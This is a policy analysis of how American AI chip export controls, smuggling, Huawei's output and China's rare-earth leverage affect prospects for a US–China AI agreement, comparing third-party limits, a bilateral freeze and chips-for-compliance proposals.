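The Cold War conditions probably hold for AI chips, although a shortage of money also slows Chinese companies. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without controls, they could not have bought as many chips as their American rivals.

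Anthropic argues that computing power is what holds Chinese companies back, and that closing loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with those companies, so one should treat its view with some caution, but independent estimates of chip production support its basic claim. Those estimates mostly concern Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's, converting the chips into the number of H100s with the same speed:

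| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's on this measure. Huawei's most powerful chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The practical gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues against relaxing the controls. It calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since three million H200s, each as fast as an H100, would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

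CFR's claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's is harder to accept. On Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia tripled its production by 2027, Huawei would need about a fortyfold increase to reach half. That is still far out of reach, but the gap between the two figures shows how much estimates of China's shortage can differ.

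Smuggling has relieved part of the shortage. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports, which is some evidence of smuggling.

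### Do they push China to build its own chips?

Huawei's production will nearly double in 2026, from about 800,000 chips in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*, American controls have shaped the company's strategy, which also benefits from growing requirements that Chinese buyers use domestic chips. Huawei's individual chips cannot match Nvidia's, so it connects more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

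Some Chinese companies say domestic chips are already good enough for large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the delivery company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American AI data center.

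Much of this "domestic" production has also depended on foreign parts. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch expects about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. It also expects the stockpile to run out that year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

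The controls therefore seem to have enlarged China's chip industry while keeping it far behind. It is hard to know how much of that industry China would have built anyway, since Beijing wanted its own chips before 2022. How soon Chinese factories could replace American chips matters most for an agreement. If they could do so soon, Beijing would gain little by demanding an end to the controls. Epoch's forecast suggests that it would gain a good deal until at least 2028.

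### What would a freeze lock in?

Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power, and China has 2 but would have bought another 4 without the chip controls. An agreement that freezes both countries at their current amounts would make China's loss of those 4 units permanent.

Without a freeze, the loss would shrink. If Chinese factories can add 1 unit a year, China will have its 6 units after four years. Its shortfall is 4 units in the first year, then 3, 2 and 1, which is equivalent to losing 10 units of computing power for one year. Under a ten-year freeze, the shortfall stays at 4 units and adds up to 40, so the same controls deprive China of four times as much computing power when a freeze follows them.

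This makes any chips China can get before a freeze unusually valuable. Beijing would have good reason to insist on open sales first, or to prolong the talks while it bought and built more. Washington would have the opposite incentive. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that several people in Washington wanted stricter chip controls first, so that the United States would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. For China, tightening controls before slowing down is the worst order.

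A fivefold lead in computing power does not mean a fivefold lead in capability, because each further step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power. One can make a rough conversion from the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-to-1 advantage is worth about 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth a little over three months:

| Case | United States | China | Ratio | Approximate American lead |
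|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeze now, with no earlier controls | 10 | 6 | 1.7 to 1 | 2 months |
| Freeze now, after the controls | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| Freeze a year later, with the controls still in force | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 1 | 9 months |

These figures are months of progress at the present pace. They don't account for distillation or differences in skill. They also understate how much computing power matters once a model exists, since a country with five times as many chips can run roughly five times as many copies of it.

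In the last case, the United States adds 10 units in a year while China adds 1. These figures are invented, but they show that waiting does not necessarily help China. Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia over the next two years. If Epoch is right, a freeze at 5 to 1 might be the best ratio China could get for some time, and Beijing might accept the freeze even if it thought the ratio unfair. But Chinese leaders may be more optimistic about their industry than Epoch is, and so prefer to wait.

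An equal ceiling of 10 units would look fairer, but the chip controls would prevent China from buying the 8 additional units it was allowed. At 1 unit a year, China would take eight years to reach the limit. Meanwhile, the United States would slowly give up its lead and might tighten the controls to preserve it.

The answer changes if the agreement restricts only third parties. Suppose it limits every other country to half a unit and leaves the two powers free to grow. The chip controls still hurt China, but the agreement doesn't add to the damage, so the shortfall still totals 10 over four years instead of 40 over ten. China also gains, because the limit keeps other countries from overtaking it while it is short of chips. This is much closer to the bargain Moscow accepted in 1968, when the treaty limited the number of nuclear powers but not the size of the Soviet arsenal.

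### Whom do they fear?

For the United States, the answer is mainly China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in an essay that Qian quotes that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, thought the United States was six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

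There is less evidence of what Beijing fears. Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. This complaint about a rival is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders worry about other countries' AI.

The superpowers also feared each other most, but the NPT restricted other countries, so a shared preference for few nuclear powers was enough for them to cooperate. Washington and Beijing could plausibly share a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, or in preventing AI agents from breaking into important systems. The incident channel they announced in September suggests that they see some danger of this kind.

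But no third country's AI seems to worry Beijing the way the prospect of a West German bomb worried Moscow. That worry gave the Soviets a reason to want a treaty even if they got nothing else from Washington. Without a similar fear, China would have less to lose by withholding its cooperation.

An agreement to keep capable models from third parties would also require Beijing to restrict its companies' main way of winning users abroad. Most Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which has made the models popular around the world. Moscow also lost some sales by being strict about nuclear exports, but it did not give away its most advanced products.

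### Would inspectors visit China?

If an AI agreement limited only third parties, it could exempt the United States and China from inspections, as the NPT exempted the nuclear powers. Other governments would presumably object, as India and Japan did in the 1960s. If the agreement limited both countries, each would want proof that the other was complying.

Some of that proof would not require a visit. Epoch estimated the size of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, the cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about its chips. Such estimates can show roughly how much computing power a site has, but not whether the operator is training a forbidden model or running a shopping service.

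The chip controls would make visits more awkward. If Epoch is right that about a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, inspectors counting chips would also be collecting evidence of violations of American export laws. Chinese operators would have good reason to hide those chips, even if Beijing meant to keep the agreement. In the freeze example, about 0.7 of China's 2 units would be smuggled. The agreement could count only legally acquired chips, which would lower China's limit to about 1.3 units, or count all chips, which would require Beijing to declare the smuggled ones.

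Washington could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, but might find this hard to explain at home, particularly after the Nvidia scandal. American companies would also have to let foreigners into the data centers where they keep their most valuable secrets, and they might resist as strongly as Moscow did over Kaliningrad.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China has a far better means of retaliation than the Soviet Union had. It mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and electronics, and it has shown it will use this position. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. In October it extended the controls to five more, and to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares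 the rule on foreign-made products to American chip controls.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. When the year was almost over, it extended the suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The licensing requirements from April 2025 remain in force and cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

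China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States gives Beijing a second way to put pressure on Washington, although China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027. Voice of America reports that many observers saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's chip controls. Chip controls can therefore start a cycle of restrictions on both sides, which the embargo on the Soviet Union never did.

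China's leverage has limits. Each time it cuts off supplies, it gives other countries another reason to open mines and refineries, just as American controls have encouraged Huawei. China would also suffer in a wider trade war over chips. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of semiconductor supplies.

China's leverage over minerals may not make an AI agreement less likely. Unlike Moscow, Beijing can respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports and leave the AI dialogue alone, which may be roughly what it has done so far. But a serious mineral embargo would do much more damage than any canceled computer sale did, and the AI talks might not survive it.

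### When would linkage pay for China?

In the earlier model, v is what China gains from cooperating, c is what it gives up by cooperating, e is the value to China of ending the chip controls, and p is the chance that Washington gives way if China withholds cooperation. China does better by withholding cooperation permanently if p × e > v − c. If China would resume cooperation after the controls ended, p would only have to exceed (v − c) ÷ (v − c + e), which is a lower threshold.

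Suppose chips are worth twice as much to China as Western computers were to Moscow in the Cold War example, so e = 8 instead of 4 under an agreement that restricts only third parties. A ten-year freeze made the same controls four times as costly, which would raise e to 32. Inspections in China might raise c to 6:

| Agreement | v | c | e | Chance needed if cooperation ends for good | Chance needed if cooperation resumes after success |
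|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPT, as in the earlier example | 10 | 3 | 4 | Never pays | 64% |
| Limits on third parties only | 10 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 47% |
| Freeze on both powers | 10 | 3 | 32 | 22% | 18% |
| Freeze with inspections in China | 10 | 6 | 32 | 13% | 11% |
| The same, but China greatly values limiting the United States | 25 | 6 | 32 | 59% | 37% |

Under a freeze, China would have reason to demand chips even if it thought Washington would probably refuse. That could change because, as the last row shows, a freeze would stop the United States from building more computing power, whereas the NPT put no limit on American weapons. If Beijing fears what the Americans might build next, that limit could be worth more to it than any restriction on third parties, and it would be more reluctant to risk the agreement by demanding chips.

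The numbers are still guesses, and the real value of p is no easier to estimate. China's control of minerals raises p, since it gives Washington something to fear besides the loss of an agreement. American confidence in keeping the AI lead could lower p. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own AI development and probably stay ahead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. If Washington believes this, it will see less need for China's cooperation and concede less to get it.

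Beijing has not publicly made an end to the chip controls a condition for discussing AI risk, but it already has an argument for linking the two if it decides that doing so would be useful. The AI dialogue came out of the Trump–Xi summits, and according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry complained that the November rule departed from the two leaders' "important consensus".

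## Could China help guarantee an AI agreement while chip controls remain?

China could probably help guarantee an agreement that limited only third parties, even while the American chip controls remained. An agreement that also limited China and the United States would be much harder to combine with the controls. A detailed draft of such an agreement, published in 2025, would end most restrictions on chip sales between the two countries. Another proposal would offer advanced chips as the reward for joining, but its author expects the first members to be American allies.

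### The work of a co-guarantor

Judging by what Moscow did for the NPT, China would have five tasks:

- help to write the rules and defend them to other governments
- restrain its own chip exports and its companies' releases of powerful models
- press other countries to join and comply
- share intelligence about violations
- let inspectors check some of its own activities

The Soviet Union put off inspections of its own plants until 1985 but did all the other work, with varying energy.

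China has moved to restrict exports of its AI, though not as part of any agreement. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in October 2026 two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defense or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both that large.

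The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The rules could also keep valuable technology at home. A good test of their purpose will be whether Beijing treats publishing a model for anyone to download as an export. The United States tried something similar in June, when its Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restrictions.

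Sharing intelligence could be harder for China than it was for the Soviet Union. When Moscow warned Washington about the test site in the Kalahari, it exposed South Africa's secrets and few of its own. If Beijing warned that a third country was secretly collecting chips, it might expose dealers who also supply Chinese companies, and American investigators would have good reason to use that information. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

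The amount of this work depends on the agreement:

| Agreement | What China gives | What China gets | Effect of chip controls | Likeliest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on third parties only | Restraint on exports and open releases; pressure on other states | A privileged position and fewer dangerous users of AI | A nuisance, mainly in tracking chips | Chinese companies keep publishing strong models |
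| Limits on both powers | A halt to its largest training runs; inspections at home | A halt to American progress and a veto over the rules | A serious obstacle | Neither government is worried enough to stop |
| Chips as the reward | Safety rules, chip tracking and audits | Advanced chips | The source of the reward, but also of Chinese distrust | Washington will not offer the chips, or Beijing will not trust the offer |

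### Limits on third parties only

In this arrangement, the closest to COCOM and the NPT, the United States and China would agree not to supply countries that refused inspections with models above a certain capability or large numbers of advanced chips. Both could keep developing AI, and the United States could keep its controls on China.

The controls would cause some trouble in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the November rule is meant to stop the diversion of chips to China. If Beijing helped track chips there, it would be helping enforce an embargo on itself. The two governments could avoid this by dividing the work. Washington and its allies, which dominate the supply of advanced chips, could track them, while Beijing concentrated on Chinese models and Huawei's chip exports.

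Restricting Chinese models is the harder part. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an agreement could control only later and better models. It would fail if Chinese companies published those too, and Beijing would have to give up some of its influence abroad to stop them from doing so.

China would also have to explain itself to the countries whose access it was limiting. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and the system to be fair and equitable, according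 to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

A private agreement between the US and China to limit everyone else would look a lot like the exclusive group that Beijing has condemned. Moscow had a similar problem, which the NPT partly solved by promising other countries civilian nuclear technology. China could ask for a comparable promise of safe AI services for developing countries. This would fit its public position better than asking for chips for itself, and it would not have to affect the American chip controls.

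Each power would also have to get its partners to join. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Trump was seeking closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan in November, as the rivalry with Beijing intensified. Washington would be better placed than Beijing to press those countries to accept inspections, just as Moscow was better placed than Washington to bring in East Germany.

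### Limits on both powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, which is much narrower than Trump's use of the word. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades.

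The draft limits the total number of calculations that developers may use to train a model:

- Runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and either side could refuse.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. China would have to stop training models that use as much computation as V3, which DeepSeek has already trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

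In return, the United States would stop too, and China would gain equal control over the rules. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical staff. Scher and colleagues admit that this would cede the American lead in AI.

The draft would also replace the present chip controls. The technical staff would track sales of AI chips between members but would normally approve them. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, and sales of chips or equipment to nonmembers would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues cite COCOM as a precedent for such trade rules, but China, unlike the Soviet Union under COCOM, would have a seat on the Council.

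They treat equipment more strictly because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country left the agreement. Washington could therefore use its veto to keep the most advanced chipmaking tools from China. But the rule also covers transfers within a member country and between other members, so China could stop an American factory from buying Dutch equipment. The two governments would probably have to trade approvals.

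Washington might try to sign such an agreement and keep its chip controls anyway. This would hurt China less than a freeze on total computing power, because the draft limits the size of each training run. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At that rate, the 758 H100s that the November rule allows a data center to provide to Chinese companies would need about 15 days:

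730 days × 16 ÷ 758 ≈ 15.4 days

Chinese companies already own far more chips than that. The controls would hardly affect the training that the draft allows, but they would limit how many people Chinese companies could serve. The November rule therefore could not replace an agreement, because a company could stay within the rule's limit and still train models that the draft forbids.

China would have two other reasons to object. The draft lets countries keep using models they trained before it takes effect but limits further training of them. If Chinese models were seven months behind when the halt began, they might stay behind for decades. Keeping the controls would also make it harder for Washington to justify an amnesty for smuggled chips.

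The two powers would still need to restrain everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Joining would be a more serious commitment than joining the NPT. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice, instead of the NPT's three months, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still act against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. The agreement would also need Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though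 Taiwan does not belong to the NPT.

Lack of political will is the most likely reason an agreement would fail, as Scher and colleagues more or less concede. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Since then the two have agreed to talk about risks and warn each other of incidents, a much smaller commitment than stopping their best AI companies.

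Even if they did agree, they might still be unable to verify compliance. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, training that takes 16 chips today would take less than one. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including AI reviews of code, international search warrants and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

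Some of these methods are not ready for use, and Beijing seems unlikely to welcome the asylum offer. Scher also cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to invent about half of the new methods behind two leading models, one of them DeepSeek's V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Large experiments would be easier to detect, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so inspectors could probably slow forbidden research even if they couldn't stop it.

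### Chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a new international AI agency that would set safety standards and check compliance. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. The agreement is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supply.

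Belfield, who wrote the proposal at the University of Cambridge, would build the system in four steps:

- Chipmakers and large buyers record who owns each advanced chip. Reports from as few as six companies would be enough to begin.
- Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded owner is responsible if a chip goes missing.
- New chips come with security features, such as a way to confirm their location.
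- Members refuse advanced chips to countries outside the agency.

The leverage depends on chips going out of date quickly. A country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long, so it has to keep complying to keep buying. Only a few suppliers need to take part at first, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield is somewhat inconsistent about China. He argues that his agreement is less hostile than the present controls because it "at least provides a path for loosening this restriction if assurances can be verified". But he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. He also proposes a US-led joint AI project that would buy the best chips first. He writes that both the project and the chip agreement would continue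 to keep China from competing at the cutting edge.

If China met every standard and received the best chips, it could compete with the United States in AI. If the controls are meant to prevent that, China could get only older or weaker chips by meeting the standards. One of Belfield's technical ideas might offer a compromise. Suppliers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer could run models on them but could not easily combine them into a cluster for training a very large model. China would get part of what it wants, and the United States would keep its advantage in training.

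The reward also has to be large enough for China to accept inspections. In the earlier illustrative model, chips were worth 8 to China, and inspections raised the burden of joining to 6. China would gain 8 − 6 = 2 by joining for the chips alone. If Chinese factories halved the value of American chips, China would lose 2 by joining (4 − 6 = −2) and would need another reason to do so.

Washington is now offering less. In November Trump said he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and related products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. When journalists asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy those chips, Guo said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear.

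Even a better offer would face distrust on both sides. The United States could stop future sales but could not easily take back chips it had already delivered. Belfield suggests chips that need regular permission from another party to keep working. That might reassure Washington, but Beijing would be letting a foreign government switch off its AI industry. Beijing is already suspicious, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

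### Do the controls give Washington leverage?

Belfield thinks the United States and its allies should preserve their control over advanced chips now so that they can use it later to support an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part.

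That is a good argument about most countries, but any serious agreement needs China whether it has many chips or few. The controls have also made China's chips harder to count by leading to smuggling. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, but smuggling disrupts that tracking.

Leverage also matters only if Washington will use it. Scher and Thiergart point out that if strong export controls and strict security preserved the American lead, the United States could, at least for a while, control the most advanced AI through its own laws and might not need an agreement with China. A government that believes this has little reason to sell chips in return for commitments.

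The leverage may not last. A News reports that Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese AI companies will increasingly need domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of its main model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. In 2024 Belfield thought an independent Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away. Epoch AI's forecast that China will remain far behind until at least 2028 suggests he was roughly right about quantity. An offer of chips would probably still be valuable for a few years, though Chinese leaders may value it less than American analysts do.

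### Do the controls give China a reason to stay out?

Chinese officials present the controls as an attack on their country's development. In July 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China strongly opposed technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". Belfield, who supports the controls, lists Chinese resentment of them among the reasons an agency that includes China might fail.

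The Soviet Union sponsored the NPT while it was the target of the COCOM embargo. China's objection is weaker against an agreement that leaves it free to catch up than against one that would make its disadvantage permanent. Official complaints are also a poor measure of what Beijing would accept in private. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November, it also called for a return to "consultation and cooperation".

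Washington could make the controls less insulting by tying them to conduct. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes export controls in a plan to pause dangerous AI training worldwide, along with a chip registry, limits on chip production and hardware that cannot exceed a set amount of training. The plan targets any training run above a threshold, whereas the November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters. Beijing could comply with a rule about conduct, but Washington would then have to supply compliant Chinese companies, which it has so far been unwilling to do.

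### Can the controls and the cooperation stay separate?

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent made clear that he thinks China could help guarantee an AI agreement while chip controls remain. In a speech earlier that month, he had said the United States and China should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

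China has behaved similarly, even if it does not defend the arrangement. On the day the chip rule took effect, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing can also separate issues when it wants to, if the Fudan scholar Zhao Minghao is right about the trade truce. In September, however, Guo said relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Beijing could later cite those words to bring chips into the talks.

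So far the separation has put little burden on either side, because neither has promised to give anything up. It could probably continue through some further steps. Scher and colleagues imagine a gradual path to their treaty that begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Both countries could keep that promise without trading any chips.

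At a later stage in the same plan, the two governments would tell each other every year where their main data centers are and how much capacity they have. This would give the United States a list of places in China to look for smuggled chips, so Beijing would probably want to know what Washington intended to do with the list before handing it over.
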